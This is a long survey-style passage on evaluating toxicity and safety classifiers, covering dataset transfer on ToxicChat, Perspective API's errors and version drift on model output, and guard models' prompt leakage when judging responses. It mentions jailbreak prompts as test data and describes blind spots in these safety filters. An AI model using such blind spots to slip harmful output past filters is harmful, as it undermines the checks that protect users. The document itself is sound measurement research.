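Training on all six older datasets together gave an F1 of 42.7, lower than training on ConvAbuse (51.6) or RealToxicityPrompts (47.7) alone. The gap with RealToxicityPrompts is several times the variation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The combined model flagged only 5.1% of the jailbreaking messages, while the model trained on ToxiGen alone flagged 80%.

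Pooling datasets sometimes helps. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Antypas and Camacho-Collados in which combining several hate-speech datasets raised average performance. Those datasets shared a subject, whereas Lin and colleagues' pool mixed racist tweets, rude comments and propositions to chatbots with film reviews, from which RoBERTa learned nothing useful. In such a mixture, the label "toxic" covers several different things, and the harmless examples may teach a model to classify unfamiliar text as harmless.

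Yin and Zubiaga describe a 2018 approach that fits this explanation. A network shared its lower layers across datasets but had a separate final classifier for each, so the shared layers could learn what the datasets had in common even if their labels were inconsistent. This clearly outperformed simple pooling. Lin and colleagues did not try this approach on ToxicChat, so their result is evidence against simple pooling, but not against other ways of training on several datasets.

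### Wording and request

A classifier can label many web comments correctly by learning which words and phrases tend to appear in toxic ones, but the harm in a prompt often lies in the request itself. A classifier that relies on wording would miss "Could you write a cheerful poem about why women should not be allowed to vote?", which is polite and contains no slur, and would wrongly flag "Why the hell does this damn loop never stop?", which swears twice but is harmless.

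Studies of web text had already found this reliance. In Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's experiment, the Wikipedia-trained classifier recognised nearly every offensive tweet that the topic model had assigned to open profanity, but it correctly classified only 26% of the harmless tweets in the same group, though there were only about 50 of them. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, cite evidence that fine-tuned classifiers give too much weight to words associated with hate, even where those words don't determine whether a text is hateful. Classifiers also miss hate that lacks such words. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a study of language models' internal representations in which open hate formed a distinct group but implicit hate was mixed in with harmless texts.

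Chatbot prompts make the problem worse because indirect harm is so common in them. As one would expect, Perspective and the Jigsaw-trained model, both trained on online comments, had low recall on ToxicChat. Most of the prompts they flagged were toxic, presumably the minority that are openly offensive.

ToxicChat's rule on jailbreaking explains little of the gap between the Jigsaw-trained and ToxicChat-trained models, although the two datasets may define toxicity differently in other ways. ToxicChat counts jailbreaking attempts as toxic whatever their wording, and a classifier could not learn that rule from online comments. Jailbreaks make up about a quarter of the toxic messages. The reported figures suggest that, with jailbreaks left out, the Jigsaw-trained model would still have found just under a quarter of the toxic messages and the ToxicChat-trained model just under two-thirds.

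By the same calculation, the model trained on RealToxicityPrompts found about 77% of the toxic messages that were not jailbreaks, more than the ToxicChat-trained model did. This complicates the contrast between wording and request, since a classifier trained on web text evidently can flag most toxic prompts. But this model could not tell a harmful request from a harmless one, perhaps because it reacted to sensitive subjects in general. A classifier trained without any examples of requests may treat a question about the history of racism much like a request for racist propaganda.

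### Limits of the experiment

The reported recall of classifiers trained on comments is likely to be slightly too high on this test set, because these classifiers would probably also miss any toxic messages that Perspective's filter kept from the annotators. The effect should be small, since nearly half of the messages that people labelled came from the unfiltered second stage.

A more serious difficulty is that the training sets contain different proportions of toxic examples. Lin and colleagues cut the older datasets to similar sizes, for example 8,000 tweets for HSTA, so the results compare kinds of text rather than what each full dataset could achieve. Judging by Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's results, size may not matter much, but the proportion of toxic examples does. About 7% of the HSTA tweets are hateful, whereas about 20% of the labels in ConvAbuse are abusive and 22% of the texts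 in RealToxicityPrompts are toxic. The model trained on HSTA had a recall of 15.9%, and the models trained on the other two had far higher recall. Some of the difference between the older datasets may therefore reflect the proportion of toxic examples rather than the kind of text. This can't explain the success of ToxicChat, where only 7% of messages are toxic and the trained model had both the highest recall and the highest precision. Lin and colleagues report no AUPRC for these models, so it is impossible to tell how much a better threshold would have helped each one.

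ToxicChat's own model was also trained and tested on messages from the same demo and the same two weeks, labelled by the same four people. Jailbreaks tend to be copies. In WildChat, many match texts that circulate online, and 211 users sent a single template 3,903 times. A random split can put copies of one template in both the training and test sets, just as tweets by the same two users ended up in both parts of the hate-speech set. The 83.5% for jailbreaks, and to a lesser degree the F1 of 72.1, may therefore overstate how well the model would do on a different chatbot or in a later month.

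Some of the errors in the 2023 experiment came from the small model it used, RoBERTa-base, and not from the task. LMSYS later trained the larger T5-large on ToxicChat and reached an F1 of 82.2, with a precision of 79.8% and a recall of 84.8%. Adding Vicuna's reply to the input had made almost no difference in the earlier experiment. LMSYS did not train T5-large on the older datasets, so it is unclear whether a larger model would also have transferred better.

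Larger models help with detecting hate speech on the web. Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on each of three datasets of social media posts and tested them on the other two. The classifiers' average ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.672, where guessing would give 0.5. BERT therefore still transferred poorly between datasets in 2026. LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.874, although the researchers did not train it on the datasets and gave it only a question about whether the post was hateful and two example posts from elsewhere. LLaMA-3's training data may have included the test posts, since Meta trained it on web text. However, OLMo-7B, another open model of similar size, reached 0.870 on texts from ToxiGen after Shubeli and colleagues removed those that matched its public training data.

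A general language model depends less on one dataset's slurs and topics, and its training text includes many requests. Even so, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) lists scores of only 0.51 to 0.61 on ToxicChat for five guard models.

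## What goes wrong when a detector built for online comments scores text written by a language model?

Researchers have also used detectors built for online comments to score language model output. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and another 29 used it to remove toxic text from training data. Much of the evidence on how Perspective API performs on model output comes from RealToxicityPrompts and the studies that reused it.

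### How RealToxicityPrompts measures a model

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score 25 model continuations of each prompt, excluding the prompt itself, and summarised the scores in two numbers. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models on many tasks, also reports the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic.

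Here is a small example with two prompts and only four continuations each.

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.30, 0.62, 0.20 | 0.62 | Yes |
| B | 0.05, 0.40, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.40 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.51, the toxicity probability is 1/2, and the toxic fraction is 1/8. Gehman and colleagues reported that GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 after toxic prompts and 0.51 after non-toxic ones.

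Because the first two metrics depend on the worst continuation, they rise with the number of continuations. Without any prompt, GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. Later studies changed the set-up but kept the names of the metrics. HELM uses five continuations per prompt. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2022) allowed up to 100 tokens per continuation instead of 20 and scored empty continuations as 0. Results from different papers would therefore often not be comparable even if Perspective made no mistakes.

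Taking the worst of 25 also multiplies the detector's mistakes. If it wrongly flags a harmless continuation with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among 25 harmless continuations is

1 − (1 − f)^25.

For f = 1%, this is 22%. A model that never wrote anything toxic would then have a toxicity probability of 0.22.

### Agreement with people on human and machine text

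Gehman and colleagues were the first to warn, in a footnote, that Perspective may be less reliable on text written by a language model. Three of them judged 100 documents from OpenWebText and 100 texts generated by GPT-2, and compared their judgements with Perspective's scores. Agreement fell from 88% on the human-written documents to 80% on GPT-2's texts, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

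With 100 texts in each sample, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are about 0.76 to 0.88 for web text and 0.52 to 0.75 for GPT-2's output, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. However, the samples also differed in length, since the web texts were whole documents and GPT-2's were snippets, usually of no more than 20 tokens. A correlation also tends to be lower in a sample where toxicity varies less. The footnote therefore shows that Perspective was less reliable on GPT-2's output, but not that machine authorship was the reason.

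The length of the generated text seems to affect how accurately a detector scores it. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that 20 tokens often gave too little context to judge toxicity. A hard cut-off could also split a word, so "assessment" might be cut to "ass" and set off the detector. When they used longer continuations and dropped unfinished sentences, Perspective's scores tended to agree better with people's judgements.

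Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, or roughly 85 English words. Its published documentation did not mention this limit. An insult near the end of a chatbot's reply of several paragraphs would not have affected the score.

### Why errors matter more after detoxification

Detoxification means changing a language model, or how it generates text, to make its output less toxic. Welbl and colleagues tried it on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a large collection of web pages. One method removed training documents that Perspective scored above a cut-off. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. Another method filtered the output. The model generated up to four continuations, and a separate BERT classifier trained on online comments scored them. The method used the first continuation scored as almost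 certainly harmless or, if none qualified, the one with the lowest toxicity score.

The table shows the toxicity probability for each version, as measured by Perspective.

| Version | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Welbl and colleagues then asked people whether the continuations added to the toxicity of the prompt. They selected 300 continuations for each version, including extra high-scoring ones because these had become rare, and weighted the results to correct for this. At least three people rated each continuation. The average human rating largely fell along with Perspective's average score, so detoxification did make the models less toxic.

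Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, however, human raters found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest measures, most of the continuations that Perspective scored as likely to be toxic were false positives. The raters often disagreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.49 for the original model). But alpha was almost the same across all versions, at 0.48, so disagreement among raters is unlikely to explain why the gap grew.

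Part of the explanation is that precision falls as harm becomes rarer. Suppose a detector catches 90% of toxic continuations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If 2,000 of a model's 100,000 continuations are toxic, it flags 1,800 of them and 98 harmless ones, for a precision of 95%. If detoxification then reduces the toxic continuations to 20, the detector flags 18 of them and 100 harmless ones, and precision drops to 15%. Most of the flags are now errors, so halving the remaining toxicity would reduce the total only from 118 to 109, a change that sampling noise could easily hide.

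The form of Perspective's scores makes this easy to overlook. Gehman and colleagues treated them as probabilities. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that still uses RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective as the judge, explains a score of 0.7 as meaning that seven out of ten human moderators would call the text toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, however, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. In such a dataset, a score of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 7 to 3 that a text is toxic. If only 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, the odds become

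7/3 × 2/98 = 0.048,

or a probability of about 4.5%. The calculation assumes that toxic and harmless texts otherwise look like those in Jigsaw's dataset, which is doubtful for model output.

Detectors flag some kinds of harmless text more often than others, so base rates explain only part of the problem. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 after the strictest training filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Earlier work had found that toxicity classifiers score text containing such identity terms too highly, partly because the terms are common in abusive comments. If a filter removes most of the openly abusive text, these mistakes make up a larger share of what still scores high.

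Dialect had a similar effect. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in African-American English and in English associated with white speakers as prompts. After the strictest training filter, Perspective gave toxicity probabilities of 0.22 for the African-American English prompts and 0.14 for the others. Human raters scored 100 continuations for each dialect and gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. Filtering with the detector also passed some of its bias on to the model, whose predictions worsened more for text in African-American English and text about some minority groups than for other text.

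False negatives are harder to find in such an experiment. Welbl and colleagues chose Perspective for the training filter because it matched the evaluation most closely. Toxic text that Perspective misses would pass the filter, and if the model learned to write similar text, Perspective would probably miss that too. Only human ratings could catch these errors, and few papers that report RealToxicityPrompts scores include many human ratings.

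### Hateful and harmless text from chatbots

GPT-2 and the model that Welbl and colleagues trained could only continue text, but in *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors mostly on chatbot output. They asked six language models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 identity groups, both directly and with jailbreaks, and labelled the answers by hand. After they removed refusals, 7,838 texts remained, 3,641 of them hateful. Perspective reached a macro F1 of 0.821, close to the best of the eight detectors (0.864). This is a respectable result for a classifier trained on comments, especially since the labels were for hate rather than toxicity in general.

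Perspective's macro F1 was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but 0.621 on text from GPT-4. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4's texts were less readable and more varied in vocabulary, and because they contained more swearing, even when harmless. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. On harmless texts alone, Perspective's accuracy fell from 81.5% for GPT-3.5 to 46.3% for GPT-4. Together with the macro F1, these figures imply that it detected about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and nearly all of GPT-4's. The drop came entirely from false positives, which fits the swearing explanation much better than the readability one.

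The swearing probably came largely from the jailbreaks, so ordinary chatbot replies would cause fewer false positives of this kind. The example still shows that an average over several models can mislead, because a detector that works well on one model's output may flag more than half of another's harmless texts.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study and added three newer models. The replication confirmed the original findings overall, but found that bias in the datasets had led to a slight overestimate. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, wrote 1,330 harmless texts and no hateful ones, even with the two jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had used. If the labels are right, any flag on these texts is a false positive, and recall can't be measured on them. The labels came from GPT-5-mini, which agreed with a human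 on 87.6% of 900 texts and tended to label harmless texts as hateful, so it is unlikely to have missed many hateful texts.

### When the detector itself changes

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without giving users a way to keep an older version. It announced some updates in an online group but told users it could not announce them all. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. The number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that counted as toxic fell by 46%, from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023. (The paper gives 49%, which doesn't match its counts.) The number of whole sentences in the highest quarter of the toxicity scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

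Models looked less toxic when the same texts were rescored and received lower scores. HELM had added models at different times and kept their original scores. In April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models. The toxic fraction changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank because many had similar toxic fractions. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place when its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The least toxic models hardly changed rank.

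Research on detoxification had the same problem. The paper introducing UDDIA, a method published a few months earlier, reported an expected maximum toxicity of 0.332 and compared it with another team's earlier scores for older methods. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods with the same version of the detector, UDDIA's figure fell to 0.236, but it looked worse relative to most of the other methods than it had originally.

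Researchers often introduced a further error by scoring new continuations with the detector's current version but keeping the dataset's old division of prompts into toxic and non-toxic. The current version rated many of the "toxic" prompts as non-toxic, so models seemed less toxic after toxic prompts than they would have if the prompts had been rescored too.

Rescoring can't show whether the newer version was more accurate. It may have stopped flagging harmless texts or started missing toxic ones, and only human labels could distinguish the two.

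### After Perspective API

Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to publish their models' continuations, record the date of scoring, and rescore old continuations before any comparison. Rescoring with Perspective will be impossible after it closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another service. Published scores will remain, but nobody will be able to check them or add a new model to an old ranking. To compare old and new models fairly, researchers will have to score their texts together with a different detector, which is impossible if nobody saved an old model's continuations and the model is no longer available.

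Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve what they could. The archive contains scores and identifiers but not the texts, so users have to get those from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. Researchers can use the archive as a fixed reference to test whether a new detector agrees with Perspective, but they can't use it to score the output of a future model.

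None of the obvious replacements for Perspective solves every problem. Anyone can keep a copy of Detoxify, but it was trained on Jigsaw's public comment data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation endpoint, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. Researchers can keep a copy of an open guard model, but its results also depend on the policy in its instructions, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers rarely track versions of these.

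Human labels now exist for a small part of RealToxicityPrompts. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) took about 1,000 of its prompts, had native speakers adapt them to other languages and cultures, and added 50 to 100 new prompts for most languages. People rated the prompts and their completions in 28 languages for overall toxicity and seven specific harms, such as insults, violence and microaggressions.

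Ten language models, including the first Llama Guard, then rated the same texts. Llama Guard had the highest raw agreement with people on the prompts, but it was almost last on weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more. Most prompts lack most of the specific harms, so a model that nearly always reports "no harm" can often agree with people while recognising little harm. Llama Guard's false-positive rate on harmless completions was about 0%, which fits this explanation, and Gemma 2B's was about 40%. All ten models recognised violence, sexual content and insults better than bias or microaggressions. GPT-4 Turbo had the best kappa, but it agreed with people much less than they agreed with each other.

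*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration, used the English part of RTP-LX to choose a replacement for Perspective. Scores from GPT-4.1-nano correlated at 0.77 with the human ratings, and scores from a small Gemma 3 model correlated at 0.72. These results show that a cheap general model can rate such prompts reasonably well without training on comments. They are not directly comparable with Perspective's 0.83 and 0.65, because the texts, raters and scales were different.

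Switching detectors also changes what a study measures. In Ai2's *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a multilingual benchmark of model output, scores from Perspective and Llama Guard were correlated. But Perspective was better at finding explicit toxicity and hate, while Llama Guard could detect subtler problems, such as a link to an inappropriate website. A model could therefore score better on one detector and worse on the other, even if both detectors were correct by their own definitions.

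## Why is judging a response a different task from judging a prompt?

Perspective API scores a chatbot's reply without the user's message. Guard models usually receive both, because a reply such as "Yes, that works well" can be harmless or harmful depending on the question. The verdict should still depend on what the chatbot contributed, but many guard models are more likely to flag a harmless reply if the user asked for something harmful.

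### The four combinations

The prompt and the response can each be safe or harmful, which gives four combinations. The examples are adapted from the papers on WildGuard, Llama Guard and Granite Guardian.

| | Safe response | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe prompt** | A user asks how to kill a Python process, and the chatbot gives the right command. | A user asks how to buy a tiger, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. |
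| **Harmful prompt** | A user asks how to put sand down someone's pants, and the chatbot declines. | A user asks how to put sand down someone's pants, and the chatbot gives steps. |

A program that copied the prompt's label to the response would miss the advice to steal a tiger and would flag the refusal. False flags on refusals are by far the more common of these errors in test data. In the test part of WildGuardMix, Liu and colleagues count 754 harmful prompts but only 285 harmful responses. At least 469 of the harmful prompts (62%) therefore received a safe response. Even with perfect prompt labels, copying them would give an F1 for responses of at most

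2 × 285 / (754 + 285) = 0.55.

A refusal has to count as safe because it gives the user nothing harmful. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a study of whether a language model's internal activations can help to detect harm, counts a response as harmful only if it gives usable information that materially helps with the harmful request. Refusals, corrections, safe alternatives and general discussion all count as safe, but working instructions count as harmful even with a warning attached. The rule is designed for harmful requests, so it is unclear how it applies to the tiger example, where the user wanted nothing harmful.

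In a live chatbot, wrongly flagging a plain refusal does little damage if the system replaces it with another refusal. Wrongly flagging a response that steered the user towards something better does more damage. Ji and colleagues also point out that judging the answer together with the question gives the operator the option of having the system generate a new answer if the first is harmful.

False flags on refusals matter more in research because they make a chatbot seem more compliant with harmful requests than it is. Suppose a chatbot refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and complies with 100. A classifier that catches all 100 harmful answers but also flags 30% of the refusals will flag 370 responses in total, so the chatbot will seem to comply with 37% of the requests instead of 10%. A chatbot that refused every request would still seem to comply with 30%.

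### Training on labels for whole conversations

A classifier can learn from its training labels to flag refusals as unsafe. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes how this problem arose in NVIDIA's data. Annotators gave each conversation one label, so a conversation with a harmful request was labelled unsafe even if the chatbot had refused. This label suited the prompt but was often wrong for the response.

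The team therefore kept "safe" labels for both the prompt and the response, but rechecked the response in every unsafe conversation. Three language models classified each of these responses as harmful or not, and the team used the majority label. To measure the effect of this relabelling, Ghosh and colleagues also trained a version of their classifier on the original conversation labels. The table shows F1 on datasets not used in training.

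| Task | Test set | Separate response labels | Conversation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | OpenAI Moderation | 0.789 | 0.793 |
| Prompt | WildGuardMix | 0.816 | 0.787 |
| Response | WildGuardMix | 0.753 | 0.511 |
| Response | XSTest-Response | 0.789 | 0.521 |

The change hardly affected prompt classification, but without separate labels the F1 for responses fell by about a third. On WildGuardMix it fell to 0.511, slightly below the 0.55 that a program could reach by copying perfect prompt labels. These tests may have slightly favoured the separate labels, because Ghosh and colleagues chose the three judges partly for their agreement with WildGuard, and both response test sets come from WildGuard's developers. That alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

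An older NVIDIA classifier has the same weakness. Rao and colleagues tested the stricter of NVIDIA's two classifiers trained on the first Aegis dataset, which had no explicit labels for responses. Its F1 for responses was 0.491 on WildGuardMix and 0.528 on XSTest-Response, close to the scores of Ghosh and colleagues' version with conversation labels.

Rao and colleagues also used its verdicts to detect refusals, counting "safe" as a refusal and "unsafe" as compliance. This is a reasonable approximation when the request is harmful. On the harmful prompts in XSTest-Response, the classifier's F1 for refusals was only 0.369, compared with 0.850 for Llama Guard 2, probably because the older classifier flagged most of the refusals as unsafe.

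Ghosh and colleagues added 5,200 synthetic replies in which a model declined harmful requests in various ways, such as by explaining the consequences or offering other help. These replies helped less clearly than the separate labels did. With these replies, F1 for responses rose from 0.847 to 0.883 on XSTest-Response but fell from 0.771 to 0.757 on WildGuardMix.

Training data can also cause the opposite error. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that two widely used training sets label nearly all refusals harmless, so guard models can judge a reply by its form rather than its content.

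### Changing only the prompt

Prompt leakage is a change in a classifier's verdict on a response when only the prompt changes. Lek and colleagues measured it by pairing each of 250 safe responses once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one, and asking guard models to classify the response each time. A classifier that judged only the response should give nearly the same verdicts in both cases.

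The table shows how many percentage points the results rose when the prompt changed from safe to unsafe. LLaDA-Guard is Lek and colleagues' own guard model.

| Guard model | Average probability of "unsafe" | Share of "unsafe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | +38.6 | +42.4 |
| WildGuard | +29.2 | +30.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +20.6 | +20.8 |
| Granite Guardian | +12.2 | +14.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | +13.8 | +13.2 |
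| LLaDA-Guard | +9.9 | +6.0 |
| NemoGuard | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| ShieldGemma | +0.8 | 0.0 |

The unsafe prompts added 106 "unsafe" verdicts for Qwen3Guard and one for NemoGuard on the same 250 responses. With 250 responses, the margin of error for the larger increases is about plus or minus five or six points, so chance can't explain them. Qwen3Guard's increase may partly reflect its settings, since Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode and some of the added verdicts may have been "controversial".

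Liu and colleagues had earlier run a more extreme version of this test on the first three Llama Guard models. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardMix and replaced every response with a single space. On average, Llama Guard 3 gave these blank responses a 62.9% probability of being safe after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. When the prompt was blank too, the probability was 98.8%. The two older versions also rated the blank responses much less safe after unsafe prompts. Liu and colleagues concluded that the models behaved as if they were classifying the prompt.

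The guard models had probably seen few blank responses in training. In this test, the prompt affected Llama Guard 3's average probability more than twice as much (46.5 points) as in Lek and colleagues' test with real responses (20.6 points). The two tests used different prompts, but the comparison suggests that Llama Guard 3 does use the response when there is one.

### Why a classifier uses the prompt at all

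The prompt is useful evidence about the response, because harmful answers mostly follow harmful requests. Lek and colleagues use Bayes' rule to separate the two sources of evidence. If x is the prompt and r is the response, the odds that the response is unsafe are the product of three factors:

- p(unsafe) / p(safe), the odds before seeing any text
- p(x | unsafe) / p(x | safe), the evidence from the prompt
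- p(r | x, unsafe) / p(r | x, safe), the evidence from the response, given the prompt

Suppose 10% of responses are unsafe, so the first factor is 1/9. Suppose a certain harmful prompt is eight times as common before unsafe responses as before safe ones, so the second factor is 8. If the response is a clear refusal, it might be 1,000 times as likely among safe responses to that prompt as among unsafe ones. The odds of harm are then 1/9 × 8 × 1/1,000, or about 0.0009, and the probability is below 0.1%. If the classifier gets no information from the response, the third factor is 1, so the odds are 8/9 and the probability is 47%.

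A classifier can therefore use the prompt and still judge refusals correctly, provided it gives the response enough weight. Leakage occurs when the prompt outweighs a response that is clearly safe. Most guard models learn to predict only the final verdict, so their training doesn't require them to separate evidence in the prompt from evidence in the response. LLaDA-Guard instead bases its score on the third factor alone, which may be why its leakage is fairly low.

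The rule also shows a weakness in the matched-response test. Some replies, such as "Yes, that works well", are safe after one prompt but not after another. If any of the 250 responses were like this, a correct classifier should have changed its verdict on them. NemoGuard raised only one additional flag, which suggests that few were, assuming it did not miss them.

The pairings may also make leakage look worse than in ordinary use. A response was presumably written for at most one of its two prompts, so at least one pairing is artificial. On SafeRLHF, where each provocative question has one safe and one unsafe answer, Lek and colleagues report an F1 of 0.92 for WildGuard and about 0.90 for the largest Qwen3Guard. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, these scores imply that WildGuard flagged at most about 16% of the safe answers and Qwen3Guard at most about 23%. Both figures are well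 below the increases in the matched-response test.

WildGuard's training data may explain this difference. It pairs harmful prompts with refusals or compliant answers, and probably contains few replies that are neither, such as a harmless answer to a different question. If many responses in the matched test were like this, WildGuard may have treated the lack of a refusal as a sign of compliance.

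### Separate templates

A template is the fixed text into which a system inserts the policy and the conversation before passing them to the guard model. Lek and colleagues attribute the low leakage of ShieldGemma and NemoGuard to their use of separate templates for prompts and responses. ShieldGemma also words its rules differently for the two tasks.

ShieldGemma's result is weak evidence for this explanation, because a classifier that hardly ever flags responses can't show much leakage. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the smallest and largest ShieldGemma models had F1 scores below 0.3 on SafeRLHF, which implies that they flagged less than about a fifth of the unsafe answers. NemoGuard's result is more convincing, because it detects harmful answers well, with an F1 of 0.92 on the same set, but hardly changed its verdicts on safe answers when the prompt changed.

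Even so, the template may not explain NemoGuard's result. Lek and colleagues cite *AEGIS2.0* for the method behind it, so its training probably included the corrected response labels and the additional refusals. Llama Guard also has different instructions for the two tasks, as Liu and colleagues show, but the third version still had a leakage of 21 points, so different instructions are evidently not always enough. Researchers would have to train one model with separate templates and another with a shared one, using the same data and labels, to find out what the template contributes.

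WildGuard uses one format for all three of its tasks, and Rao and colleagues compared it with models trained on only one. For responses, the combined model averaged an F1 of 0.824 on public benchmarks, against 0.764 for the single-task model, and the two were nearly equal on WildGuardMix (0.754 and 0.748). Learning the tasks together therefore did not lower its benchmark scores, and may have helped. None of these models was run on the matched-response test, so it is unclear whether training on a single task would have reduced leakage.

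### Predicting the prompt's label from the reply

Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ToxicChat to predict whether a user's message was toxic, using Vicuna's reply, the message itself, or both. They expected the reply to help because it might contain an apology and a refusal or, if Vicuna missed the problem, openly toxic text that would be easier to detect.

| Text given to the classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks flagged |
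|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 68.6 | 58.7 | 63.3 | 54.4 |
| User's message | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |
| Both | 76.4 | 69.2 | 72.6 | 82.8 |

The classifier that never saw the message it was judging scored an F1 of 63.3. The best model trained on an older dataset, ConvAbuse, scored only 51.6 even though it read ToxicChat's messages. Vicuna's replies therefore contained a good deal of information about the prompts. But adding the replies to the messages raised the score by only 0.5 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. Lin and colleagues concluded that including replies might not be helpful.

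An operator of a chatbot like Vicuna would therefore gain little by waiting for the reply before judging the prompt. The result may depend on the chatbot, however. Vicuna was an early open model, and if a chatbot refused harmful requests more consistently, its replies would show more clearly which prompts were harmful.

ToxicChat's labels all concern the user's message, so the experiment does not show that the prompt is enough for judging a response. An apology in the reply is a sign of a toxic prompt but also of a safe response, so training a response classifier on these labels would teach it to flag refusals.

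### Responses from different chatbots

The distribution of responses also depends on which chatbot wrote them. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on ten language models' responses to jailbreak attempts, using data from HarmBench. The table shows the lowest and highest F1 for four of the guard models.

| Guard model | Lowest F1 (responding model) | Highest F1 (responding model) |
|---|---|---|
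| Llama Guard | 44.4 (Llama 2) | 74.6 (Koala) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 (Llama 2) | 91.2 (Starling) |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 31.2 (Llama 2) | 89.3 (Zephyr) |
| WildGuard | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 94.5 (Zephyr) |

Aegis-Guard-Defensive is the stricter NVIDIA classifier that Rao and colleagues tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that guard models generalise less well if their training responses all come from one source. NVIDIA trained Aegis-Guard on responses from Mistral, and Meta trained Llama Guard on responses from its own Llama models, while WildGuard's training responses come from a wider range of models. WildGuard's scores varied less, which fits this explanation. Llama Guard's results fit it less well, since it scored lowest on responses from Llama 2, which should have most resembled its training data.

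The base rate of harmful responses may explain much of the variation. Eight of the nine guard models had their lowest F1 on Llama 2, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, so probably few of its 69 responses were harmful. A classifier that catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would have an F1 of 0.84 if 300 of 600 responses were harmful, but only 0.59 if 60 were.

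Each responding model contributed only 33 to 69 responses, so a few verdicts could change an F1 by several points. Differences in the base rate would tend to move all guard models' scores in the same direction, but the scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. Llama Guard had a much lower F1 on responses from Solar (54.2) than on those from Koala (74.6), whereas Llama Guard 3 did better on Solar (84.1) than on Koala (77.5). Some of the variation may therefore come from the way different chatbots write. Measuring recall and false positives separately for each chatbot, on larger samples, would show how much.

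## How much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of harm and wrong labels?

A classifier can also score lower on a test set because the labels follow a different policy from its own, or because some of the labels are wrong. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows an extreme case of the first problem. Language models wrote its test texts from more than 150 official policies in eight fields, including finance and law. OpenAI's text moderation endpoint had an F1 of 0 out of 100 in both finance and law, while a Granite Guardian model with 3 billion parameters had 90.4 in finance and 80.2 in law. None of the endpoint's categories covers insider trading or forged evidence, so it was right under its own policy not to flag such texts.

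### Four texts under four policies

Everyday texts can also get opposite labels. The table shows how four policies, as worded, would apply to invented exchanges in which the chatbot does what the user asks. The last column uses the Llama Guard 4 policy reproduced in *CourtGuard*.

| Exchange | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | BeaverTails | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit love scene between adults, for a novel | Unclear | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
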